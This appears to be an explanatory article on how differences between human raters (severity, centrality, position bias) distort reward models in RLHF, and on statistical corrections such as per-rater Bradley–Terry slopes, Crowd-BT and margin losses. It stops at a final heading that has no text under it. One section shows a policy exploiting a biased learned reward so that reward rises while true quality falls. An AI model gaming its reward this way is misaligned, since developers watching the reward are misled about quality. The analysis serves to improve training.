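# Normalising human rater scores in reward modelling and preference data

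## How are human ratings used to train a reward model, and in what ways do raters differ?

Reward modelling means training a model on human judgements of AI outputs so that it can score new outputs without human raters. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping how chatbots behave. Raters read answers written by a language model and either rate each one on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, or say which of two is better. The reward model learns from these judgements to give any answer a single score. Developers then use the scores to train the language model further, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

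Raters use rating scales differently. Some score harshly, some generously, and some rarely score away from the middle, so two people who think equally well of an answer may give it a 4 and a 6. Normalisation is any transformation that puts such scores on a common scale. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), an editorial on the statistics of examination marking, traces the problem of differing raters back to Francis Edgeworth's 1890 paper on the element of chance in competitive examinations. Most normalisation methods also come from testing and related fields, and only a few studies have tried them on reward models.

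### From judgements to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with one small part added. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the common design, in which a linear layer turns the model's internal representation at the end of the answer into one number. The meaning of that number depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

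With ratings, the simplest loss is the squared error:

loss = (reward model's score − rater's rating)²

If a rater gave an answer 6 and the model's output is 4.5, the squared-error loss is 2.25, and training moves the output up. When several raters have scored the same answer, the mean of their ratings gives the smallest total loss, so the absolute level of every rating affects the output the model is trained towards. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper on correcting for individual raters, includes models that learn directly from scores to predict the coherence scores in HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA.

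With comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the probability becomes the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

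The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives an example in which someone asked two models who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, it gives that choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores GPT-4's answer 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores GPT-4's answer 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets wrong. As Lambert notes, only differences in score matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves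 every probability unchanged. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore has no natural zero, whereas a model fitted by squared error uses the raters' scale.

Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that common practice is to train reward models on comparisons between answers and keep ratings as supplementary information. Raters often grade how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but training may discard that grade. In an early RLHF project at Anthropic, raters chose from eight levels, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred.

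Ratings can also be converted into comparisons, with the higher-rated answer as the winner. Four rated answers to one prompt yield six pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, describes this conversion for one dataset and adds a filter that drops any pair whose answers differ by less than 10% in quality. Such a filter will tend to discard more pairs from a rater who bunches scores together than from one who spreads them out, even if both see the same differences between the answers.

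### Slope, offset and noise

A simple equation, with its own slope and offset for each rater, covers the two most familiar differences:

score = slope × quality + offset + noise

Quality is a common scale that nobody observes directly; let an average answer have quality 0. The offset is then the score that a rater gives an average answer, and the slope is the number of points the rater adds for each further unit of quality. Noise covers everything else, including the different score that the same rater might give the same answer on another day. Here are three invented raters on a 1–7 scale, without the noise:

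| Rater | Slope | Offset | Poor answer (quality −2) | Average answer (quality 0) | Good answer (quality +2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

All three raters ranked the answers in the same order, but Ben uses a 3 for an average answer and Chloe uses it for a poor one.

Ben shows severity, a tendency to score outputs lower than other raters would. He gives a 3 where Ana gives a 4. The opposite is leniency. According to Eckes, specialists generally consider severity and leniency the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. Chloe shows centrality, a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale. She gives a 3 where Ana gives a 2, and a 5 where Ana gives a 6. A rater with the opposite tendency, extremity, would give those outputs a 1 and a 7.

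Other effects do not fit into one slope and one offset. Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences scores on criteria that should be separate. For example, a rater who likes an answer's style gives it 6 for both clarity and accuracy, although it contains a plain factual error and other raters give it 2 for accuracy. Drift occurs when a rater's standards change over time, so that an answer they would score 5 on Monday gets a 4 on Friday. Eckes also lists harshness that depends on the situation, such as the group of examinees or the type of task. The equivalent for AI outputs might be a rater who scores coding answers like everyone else but takes a point off anything about politics.

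The equation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that raters agree about quality and differ only in how they report it, which is doubtful for answers about abortion but much less so for answers about arithmetic. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, and it ignores the ends of the scale, though Ben can't give a lower score to an answer worse than one he scored 1. The many-facet Rasch model, from educational testing, treats ratings as ordered categories, so it doesn't assume equal steps. Still, the equation's slope and offset are easy to estimate and interpret, and Raj uses the same equation with a reward model's output in place of quality.

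### Why identical rankings can count as disagreement

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters agree on the same outputs, beyond chance. One widely used measure is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits datasets where each person sees only a fraction of the outputs. Its formula is:

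alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

When researchers treat ratings as numbers, they measure disagreement as the average squared difference between pairs of ratings. Observed disagreement uses pairs of ratings of the same output, while expected disagreement uses all possible pairs in the pool, regardless of output. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

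Suppose one rater gives four answers a 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a second rater gives the same answers a 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their rankings match exactly and the correlation between their scores is 1. But their scores always differ by 3 points, so the observed disagreement, measured as the average squared difference, is 9. The average squared difference across all pairs of the eight ratings is 8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9/8, or about −0.13, which is worse than chance. The negative alpha comes entirely from the difference in offset, and adding 3 to each of the second rater's scores would bring alpha to 1.

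Eckes separates coefficients of consensus, which measure whether raters give the same score, from coefficients of consistency, such as Pearson's correlation, which measure whether their scores rise and fall together. Alpha in this form is a measure of consensus. From a low value alone, a developer cannot tell whether raters disagree about the quality of the answers or only about which numbers to assign, and these are very different problems for training a reward model. A high value doesn't prove the data are good either, since, as Eckes points out, raters can show high consensus and high consistency and still be inaccurate. This might happen if they all favoured longer answers. These coefficients also describe the group, so they don't show which raters are severe.

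### Three operations under one name

"Calibration" and "normalisation" cause confusion in this field because researchers use both words for operations on quite different things.

Aligning human raters means removing or modelling differences in slope and offset between their scores, so that a 5 represents the same judgement whoever gave it. This requires knowing which rater gave each score.

A reward model's probabilities are well calibrated when they match the choices that people make. If the Bradley–Terry formula yields 0.8 for a large set of pairs, raters should have picked the favoured answer in about 80% of them. Doubling every reward would leave the rankings unchanged but raise that 0.8 to 0.94, making the model overconfident. Raj proves that a correction with a positive slope cannot change which answer scores higher, so the share of pairs that the model gets right stays fixed while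 its log-loss can improve or worsen.

Reward rescaling takes place later, during reinforcement learning. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust the language model according to how far an answer's reward is above or below the expected reward. Engineers often subtract a mean from these differences and divide by a standard deviation to keep the adjustments from becoming too large or too small. The arithmetic resembles standardising one rater's scores, but these numbers come from a model and carry no record of who rated what, so rescaling them cannot correct for a rater's severity.

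Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use "calibration" to mean removing a trained reward model's bias towards long answers. They estimate the typical reward for answers of similar length and subtract it. They report an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. Their method does not correct for differences between raters.

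### PRISM, a dataset with rater identities

To study how raters use a scale, researchers need many scores from each person and a stable identifier for each rater. Few public datasets offer both. The main exception is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then talked with language models. Participants were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and earned £9 an hour. The dataset holds 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to the rater's pseudonymous identifier and detailed profile.

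Each PRISM participant began a conversation by writing a prompt and received answers from up to four models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 (some later papers write 0 to 100) but hid the number because seeing it might have anchored later scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. Professional raters typically work from detailed instructions, so PRISM participants may differ more in how they use the scale than raters for a commercial dataset would.

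The interface affected the raw scores, which cluster at 50, where the slider started, and at 1 and 100, the two ends. In the opening turn, most participants' scores centred near the midpoint or slightly above it and covered more than half of the scale. In later turns the scores were higher and closer together, as one would expect once both answers came from a model the participant already liked. Two papers reanalyse the scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds a median range of 52 points within a conversation, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an average rating of 81.7 for the answers participants chose and 54.1 for the rest. So participants as a group used the slider to make substantial distinctions between answers, though these figures show little about any one participant.

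Kirk and colleagues collected ratings rather than rankings, although they knew ratings would be harder to compare between people. They chose ratings because these show how strongly someone prefers an answer and can be converted into rankings later, but not the reverse. In hindsight, they wrote, it might have been wiser to make participants rank the answers, or to collect both. They also plotted the scores after standardising them within each participant. Comparing participants is harder still because they wrote their own prompts and rated, on average, only 14 of the 21 models. A participant's low average could therefore be due to harsh scoring, hard questions or being assigned weaker models by chance.

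Raj fits a slope and an offset to each of 1,394 PRISM participants. Some participants compress the scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. The slopes and offsets are almost uncorrelated (0.09), so harsh raters are not especially likely to compress the scale. Demographics explain very little of this variation. Raj tests age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English, and only the link between gender and offset remains significant after correction for multiple tests. It accounts for 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

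The slopes need more caution than the offsets. Raj measures them against the output of a reward model that picked the preferred answer in 64% of pairs from participants who were not in its training data. A participant with unusual tastes would get a low slope even if they used the full scale, because their scores would not rise with the model's.

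## How do differences between raters change what the reward model learns?

A reward model trained on ratings by squared error learns the average rating to expect for an answer. In the usual design it receives the text of the prompt and the answer, but not the identity of the rater. Combining this with the slope-and-offset equation gives its training target:

target for an answer = average of (slope × quality + offset) over the raters who score answers like it

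Most answers get only a few ratings, so the reward model has to pool ratings of answers with similar features. If the same mix of raters scores every kind of answer, their average offset is constant and cancels out when the model compares two answers. If the mix varies, differences in average offset enter the learned scores, and the training data can't be used to separate them from differences in quality.

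### Random assignment turns offsets into noise

Suppose long answers deserve a score of 4.0 and short ones 4.5. Two raters agree about quality, but the lenient rater adds 1 to every score and the severe rater subtracts 1. If a coin toss decides who scores each answer, long answers get 5 or 3 equally often and average 4.0. Short answers get 5.5 or 3.5 and average 4.5, so the reward model learns the correct gap of half a point.

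Single ratings are much less reliable. For a random pair of one long and one short answer, there is a one-in-four chance that the lenient rater scored the long one and the severe rater scored the short one, which puts the long answer ahead by 5 to 3.5. With 10 ratings of each kind, the standard error of the gap is about 0.45, almost as large as the gap. With 100 of each, it falls to 0.14. These figures assume that a separate coin toss assigns each answer to a rater. If an employer hands out work in large batches, how well the offsets average out depends on the number of batches, which may be small even when there are many ratings.

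PRISM gives a rough idea of how large offsets are in practice. Raj estimates their variance at 115.7 on the 100-point slider, a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. Predicting the ratings with one straight line for all participants gave a typical error of 25.5 points, so offsets account for a little under a fifth of the squared error. This share may overstate how much raters differ in severity, since participants rated different prompts and models.

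*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) replaced human raters with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, and added noise fitted to real crowd ratings. In those ratings, a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person. Noise with the same variance as the human ratings cut the improvement from training by about 30%, while noise with a fifth of that variance did no visible harm. The system learned directly from each noisy score, so a reward model that pools many ratings first might lose less of that improvement.

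### Correlated assignment turns offsets into a false preference

Now suppose the lenient rater scores 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones, perhaps because that rater handles most of the coding questions. The averages become:

long answers: 0.8 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 4.6

short answers: 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.9

Long answers now have the higher average, although both raters give short answers half a point more. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't help, because the averages converge on 4.6 for long answers and 3.9 for short ones. A less lopsided split can also reverse the order. If the lenient rater scores 62.5% of the long answers and 37.5% of the short ones, both kinds average 4.25, and any stronger imbalance puts long answers ahead.

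An ordinary held-out test would miss the error, because the test ratings come from the same raters, assigned to responses in the same way. A model that outputs 4.6 and 3.9 has an average squared error of 0.64 there. A model that outputs the true values, 4.0 and 4.5, looks worse, with an error of 1.00.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show a related failure in reward models trained on comparisons. They took a dataset with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. When they raised the correlation between the two scores in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two scores favoured different responses, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

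Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment is closer to the problem of who rates what. It uses comparisons that Anthropic collected with two kinds of prompt, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and adds synthetic labels for each pair under the other objective. They varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt. When it always matched, accuracy on mismatched pairs fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the models received the objective as an input. Accuracy rose as the objective and prompt type became less correlated, and a design that discouraged the model from encoding the prompt type helped further. However, these simulated raters had different objectives, whereas the lenient and severe raters above have the same preferences but report them differently.

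Correlated assignment can arise without anyone planning it. Specialists score answers in their own field, and raters who join late may mostly score the newest model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar are particularly concerned about users who write the prompts and judge the answers. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users would. The text may even contain clues about who the rater is. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models trained on language-understanding datasets could identify the people who had written many of the examples. Raters seldom write the answers they score, but PRISM participants wrote the prompts.

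This is another possible explanation for a reward model's bias towards length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounding factor that distorts what a reward model learns about human preferences. In the example above, the bias towards length appears even though neither rater likes long answers.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) reports some evidence of the problem in ratings of real AI outputs. It reanalysed OpenAI's data on news summaries, in which 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources on 7-point scales. Among the AI systems, one trained by supervised learning had the highest raw average. Under a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates rater severity and summary quality together, two systems trained with human feedback ranked highest, above even the human-written summaries. One of the two had received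 scores from a notably harsh rater who kept to the middle of the scale. The paper concludes that some systems looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them.

There are reasons to doubt the size of that change. Most raters scored every summary of each article they took on, which should have spread their severity fairly evenly across the systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. This makes scores harder to compare between systems. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

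Few studies test the mechanism directly. None of the studies discussed above trained a reward model on ratings in which harsh and lenient raters scored systematically different kinds of answers.

### Wide spreads and mixed pairs

Slopes matter even when every rater scores every answer. Suppose Ana and Chloe from the earlier table disagree about two answers. Ana thinks answer A is good and answer B is poor, so she gives them 6 and 2. Chloe holds the opposite view just as strongly, but she compresses the scale and gives them 3 and 5. The averages are 4.5 for A and 3.5 for B, which favours Ana's preference because her slope is twice Chloe's. If a second rater gave the same scores as Chloe, both answers would average 4.

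This weighting makes sense if Chloe uses a narrow range because she sees little difference between the answers. If she does it only out of habit, her opinion counts half as much as Ana's for no good reason. A wide spread doesn't show that a rater is discerning, either. Someone who clicks on 1 and 7 at random adds far more noise to an average than someone who clicks on 3 and 5 at random.

Offsets can also remain after ratings are converted into comparisons. In PRISM, one participant scores all the answers in a conversation, so both scores in a pair from that conversation have the same offset. The offsets can differ when a developer pools ratings and pairs one rater's score with another's. With the 80/20 split above, a randomly chosen long answer beats a randomly chosen short one in 64% of pairs, the share in which the lenient rater scored the long answer and the severe rater scored the short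 one. A Bradley–Terry model would learn a score difference of about 0.58 in favour of long answers, although both raters would choose the short answer if they compared the two directly.

Dropping pairs with similar ratings, as *P-GenRM* does, would make the problem worse here. Two scores from the same rater differ by half a point, while scores from different raters differ by at least 1.5. A filter that drops gaps below 1 point would remove every pair scored by a single rater, and long answers would win 94% of the remaining pairs. Building each pair from one rater's scores removes the offset between raters, though differences in slope can still affect how strong a preference appears.

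### What policy training does with the error

During reinforcement learning, developers call the language model the policy. They usually train it to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise:

average of r(x,y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y, averaged over the policy's answers, and π_ref is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy is:

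π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

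**An error that depends only on the prompt cancels out.** Suppose a severe rater scores every answer to tax questions one point too low. The numerator and Z(x) are both multiplied by exp(−1/β), so the policy stays the same. Adding any function of the prompt to the reward also leaves the Bradley–Terry likelihood unchanged, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note. The error would matter if a developer kept only answers with a reward above a fixed cut-off, such as 5, because some good answers to tax questions would be excluded.

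This is a good reason to have the same rater score all the answers to a prompt. Translation researchers do something similar when they compare systems. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that these comparisons became more accurate when the same raters scored the corresponding sentences. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied how to assign items to raters so that system rankings stay stable. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) adopted its within-subject design to reduce rater bias.

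The error cancels exactly only if the reward model attributes it to the prompt. If a lenient rater scores all the coding answers, and most of those are long, the model could learn that coding prompts get higher scores, which is harmless. It could also learn that long answers get higher scores, which fits the same data almost as well and carries over to other prompts.

**A common slope acts like a change in β.** If all raters compress the scale by half, the exponent becomes 0.5 × r(x,y)/β, which is the same as doubling β. The policy stays closer to the starting model, and the developer can compensate by lowering β. A single adjustment won't work if the slope varies by topic. If raters like Chloe score the coding answers and raters like Ana score everything else, the penalty is effectively twice as strong for coding, and the policy improves less there.

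Simulations suggest that a distortion shared by all scores does limited damage. Nguyen and colleagues imitated harsh and lenient raters by raising every score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power, which changes the gaps between scores but preserves their order. Training kept at least 90% of its benefit in most settings. The largest loss, 35%, came with the harshest simulated raters, who turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020), which used simulated ratings to choose between translation systems, also found that distorted feedback had little effect overall and that harshness did the most damage. Neither simulation made harshness depend on the kind of translation being rated.

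**An error tied to features of the answer becomes a target.** In the long-and-short example, the true reward favours short answers by 0.5 and the learned reward favours long ones by 0.7. If the starting model writes each kind half the time, the best policy writes long answers this often:

| β | With the true reward | With the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 97% |

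The policy exploits the error more as the penalty decreases. At β = 0.2, the average learned reward rises from 4.25 to 4.58 while true quality falls from 4.25 to 4.01, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found a comparable failure on three benchmark tasks, where learned rewards relied on features that did not cause the preferences and failed to produce the desired behaviour. Those misleading features did not come from differences in rater severity.

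### Why rescaling the reward model's outputs cannot repair the order

Once the reward model gives long answers 4.6 and short ones 3.9, subtracting a constant, dividing by a standard deviation or applying any other increasing function leaves long answers ahead. Raj's proof also covers best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A decreasing function would put short answers first, but it would also reverse every ranking the model had got right.

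Rescaling can still affect reinforcement learning, because it changes the effective β. That may partly explain why a policy in one of Raj's experiments held up better with corrected rewards. But a higher effective β weakens the policy's correct preferences along with the false one.

The outputs don't show who rated what, so a reward of 4.6 could belong to an answer worth 4.6 that a balanced mix of raters scored, or to an answer worth 4.0 that mostly lenient raters scored. Correcting for length directly, as Huang and colleagues do, could remove the false advantage of long answers, but it would also remove the real half-point advantage of short ones.

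The correction therefore has to use rater identities, either on the ratings before training or within the training itself. In the example, subtracting 1 from each of the lenient rater's scores and adding 1 to each of the severe rater's restores the averages to 4.0 and 4.5, regardless of who gave which scores. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) standardised each rater's 5-point ratings of translations, averaged the standardised ratings for each translation, and trained a reward model on the averages using squared error. Reinforcement learning with that model improved translation quality by 1.1 BLEU points, using ratings of only 800 translations. They did not train a second reward model on the raw ratings, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from correcting for the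 raters.

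## Do comparisons between two answers remove the problem?

Comparisons remove part of it. When the same rater judges both answers, the rater's offset applies equally to each and can't affect which one wins. Subtracting the slope-and-offset equation for answer B from the one for answer A shows why:

score(A) − score(B) = slope × (quality(A) − quality(B)) + noise(A) − noise(B)

Ben scores every answer one point lower than Ana, but both of them put a good answer 4 points ahead of a poor one, so they make the same choices. The slope is still in the equation. If the difference between the two noise terms follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the chance of choosing A is:

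P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(slope × (quality(A) − quality(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function. If every rater has a slope of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

In a comparison, only the size of a rater's slope relative to their noise matters. Suppose Chloe compresses the scale out of habit, so that her errors and the gaps between her scores are both half the size of Ana's. She then picks the better answer as often as Ana does, and comparisons remove her centrality along with her offset. If the gaps are halved but her errors are as large as Ana's, she picks the worse answer more often than Ana does. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) makes this explicit by putting all raters on the same quality scale and dividing each rater's noise by an accuracy γ. A rater with a high γ nearly always picks the better answer, one with a γ near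 0 guesses, and one with a negative γ tends to pick the worse answer.

A slope estimated from comparisons therefore measures reliability. The slopes Raj estimated from PRISM's slider can't replace it, because a participant who used a narrow range may have used it very consistently.

### Why one slope cannot fit two raters

Suppose Chloe's slope in comparisons is 0.5 and a fourth rater, Dan, has a slope of 2. Each judges half the pairs, and the developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to all their choices.

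| Difference in quality | Chloe picks the better answer | Dan picks the better answer | Pooled share | Slope implied by the pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% | 91% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 95% | almost 100% | 98% | 0.62 |

No single slope fits every row. For tiny differences, the implied slope is close to 1.25, the average of the two raters' slopes. It falls towards 0.5 as the pairs get easier, because Dan hardly ever errs on easy pairs and Chloe makes nearly all the remaining mistakes.

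The model cannot fit all of Chloe and Dan's combined choices exactly, because its score differences add up. If four answers have qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the choices between neighbours imply three score gaps of 1.11, or 3.32 in total. At that gap, the best answer should beat the worst in 96.5% of direct comparisons, but Chloe and Dan together pick it only 90.8% of the time.

When different raters judge different pairs, the order of the answers can be wrong as well as the spacing. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 3, 1 and 0. Chloe compares A with C and picks A 82% of the time, while Dan compares B with C and picks B 88% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices puts A 1.5 ahead of C and B 2 ahead of C, so B ranks above A. Yet both raters would usually choose A over B if they saw the two together, Chloe 73% of the time and Dan 98%. More comparisons of the same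 kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. Random assignment is as useful for comparisons as it is for ratings. If a coin toss decided who judged each pair, A would lead C by 2.28 and B would lead C by 1.11, so A would correctly rank above B.

### Biases that survive a comparison

An offset cancels only if it is the same for both answers. A rater who takes a point off long answers will favour the short one whenever the two differ in length. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe an earlier model by Ferrara and colleagues that gives each rater a bias towards or against a group of items. When only answer A belongs to the group, the formula becomes:

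P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + the rater's bias)

Showing answers in pairs can also bias raters towards whichever comes first or second. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters compared pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order stops a position bias from favouring any particular kind of answer, but the bias still adds noise.

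*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) proposes a correction. In its model, as Shejole and colleagues summarise it, a rater judges the items on quality with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features such as position. Each rater has a separate sensitivity to each feature.

### Bradley–Terry models with a term for each rater

A developer who knows who made each comparison can estimate a slope for every rater along with the rewards:

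loss = −log σ(the rater's slope × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The data alone can't fix the scale of the rewards in this formula, because doubling every reward and halving every slope leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by setting the mean of the rewards to 0 and their root mean square to 1. Raters also need to overlap in what they judge. If Chloe only compares A with C and Dan only compares B with C, a difference in their slopes could explain their choices, but the choices would fit equally well if both had a slope of 1 and A were worse than B.

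Even with enough overlap, the loss is harder to minimise than the ordinary one. Jin and colleagues show that the loss is convex in either the scores or the slopes when the other is fixed, but not in both at once. They therefore alternate between adjusting the scores a little and adjusting the slopes.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced an earlier alternative known as Crowd-BT. It has no slopes. Instead, each rater has a probability η of following the Bradley–Terry model and a probability 1 − η of following its reverse:

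P(rater prefers A to B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

In Crowd-BT, an η of 1 describes a perfectly reliable rater, 0.5 a random one, and 0 someone who reverses every preference. The two kinds of model make different predictions about easy pairs. Chloe picks the better answer 62% of the time when the difference is 1, which Crowd-BT would reproduce with an η of about 0.765. At a difference of 6, the slope model predicts that she chooses correctly 95% of the time. Crowd-BT predicts only 76%, because in that model she reverses her judgement as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Crowd-BT would therefore suit a rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button or misreads the instructions, while a slope suits someone who struggles to see small differences.

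Crowd-BT needs an adjustment when comparisons are sparse. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* describes Chen and colleagues' solution, which adds an imaginary item and an imaginary perfect rater who compares that item with every real one, recording one win and one loss each time. This connects all the items and keeps their scores from becoming extreme. According to Shejole and colleagues, the method also needs gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, to give each rater a starting value.

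Tests on real comparisons show small gains. Shejole and colleagues used two datasets with known correct answers. In one, 4,091 raters made about 250,000 judgements on which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 raters made about 11,800 judgements on which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows the share of pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Method | Faces | Reading passages |
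|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Slope for each rater (Jin and colleagues) | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| Slope for each rater (Shejole and colleagues) | 79.2% | 69.6% |

These results don't show which kind of model is better. Crowd-BT did slightly better on the reading passages, but Jin and colleagues report that their model beat existing methods at judging the difficulty of English texts.

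The gain on faces may have been tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed gold questions with large age gaps. Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad raters, up to 44% of the total, who clicked at random, always chose the same side, or deliberately reversed their answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model lost a lot of accuracy, and the models with a slope for each rater held up best. Rater-specific models seem most useful against careless or hostile raters, and much less useful for a workforce that has already been screened.

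These experiments all estimate a separate score for each item, whereas a reward model has to predict scores for answers outside its training data. Shejole and colleagues leave training such a model to future work.

### How "much better" brings the scale back

A bare choice between two answers has no scale to stretch or compress, but a graded choice does. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters said whether the better answer was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which Wang and colleagues coded as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. They compared three ways of training on these grades:

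plain loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The plain loss ignores the grade. The margin loss, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the team behind Meta's Llama 2 (2023), pushes for a larger gap when the rater reports a stronger preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the training data. If a reward model already puts the chosen answer 1 ahead, the losses are:

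| Grade | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |

Using the grades makes sense if they mean the same thing to every rater. Suppose instead that Ana prefers A and calls it "much better", while Chloe prefers B just as strongly but calls it "slightly better" because she avoids the ends of every scale. With the plain loss, their votes cancel and the best-fitting gap between the answers is 0. With the scaled loss, Ana's vote counts three times as much as Chloe's, and the best-fitting gap is 1.10 in favour of A. With the margin loss, the gap is 1 in favour of A. Using grades therefore reintroduces the weighting by slope that affects averages of ratings.

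Wang and colleagues filtered their data to reduce disagreement between raters. Three to five raters judged most pairs. For each pair, they kept the three grades closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of tasks in which those three grades were more than 2 points apart, and then the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that rise follows automatically from keeping the three closest grades.

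The filter also seems to have improved the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the team put back the tasks with widely spread grades, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the grades instead of the closest three. But filtering treats each judgement in isolation. If three raters say "slightly better" and a fourth says "much better", the filter drops the fourth grade, whether that rater always exaggerates or has noticed a serious error. A rater who favours extreme grades still influences the average when their grade is among the closest three. Correcting for how each rater uses the grades might keep more of the data, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

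### What a bare choice throws away

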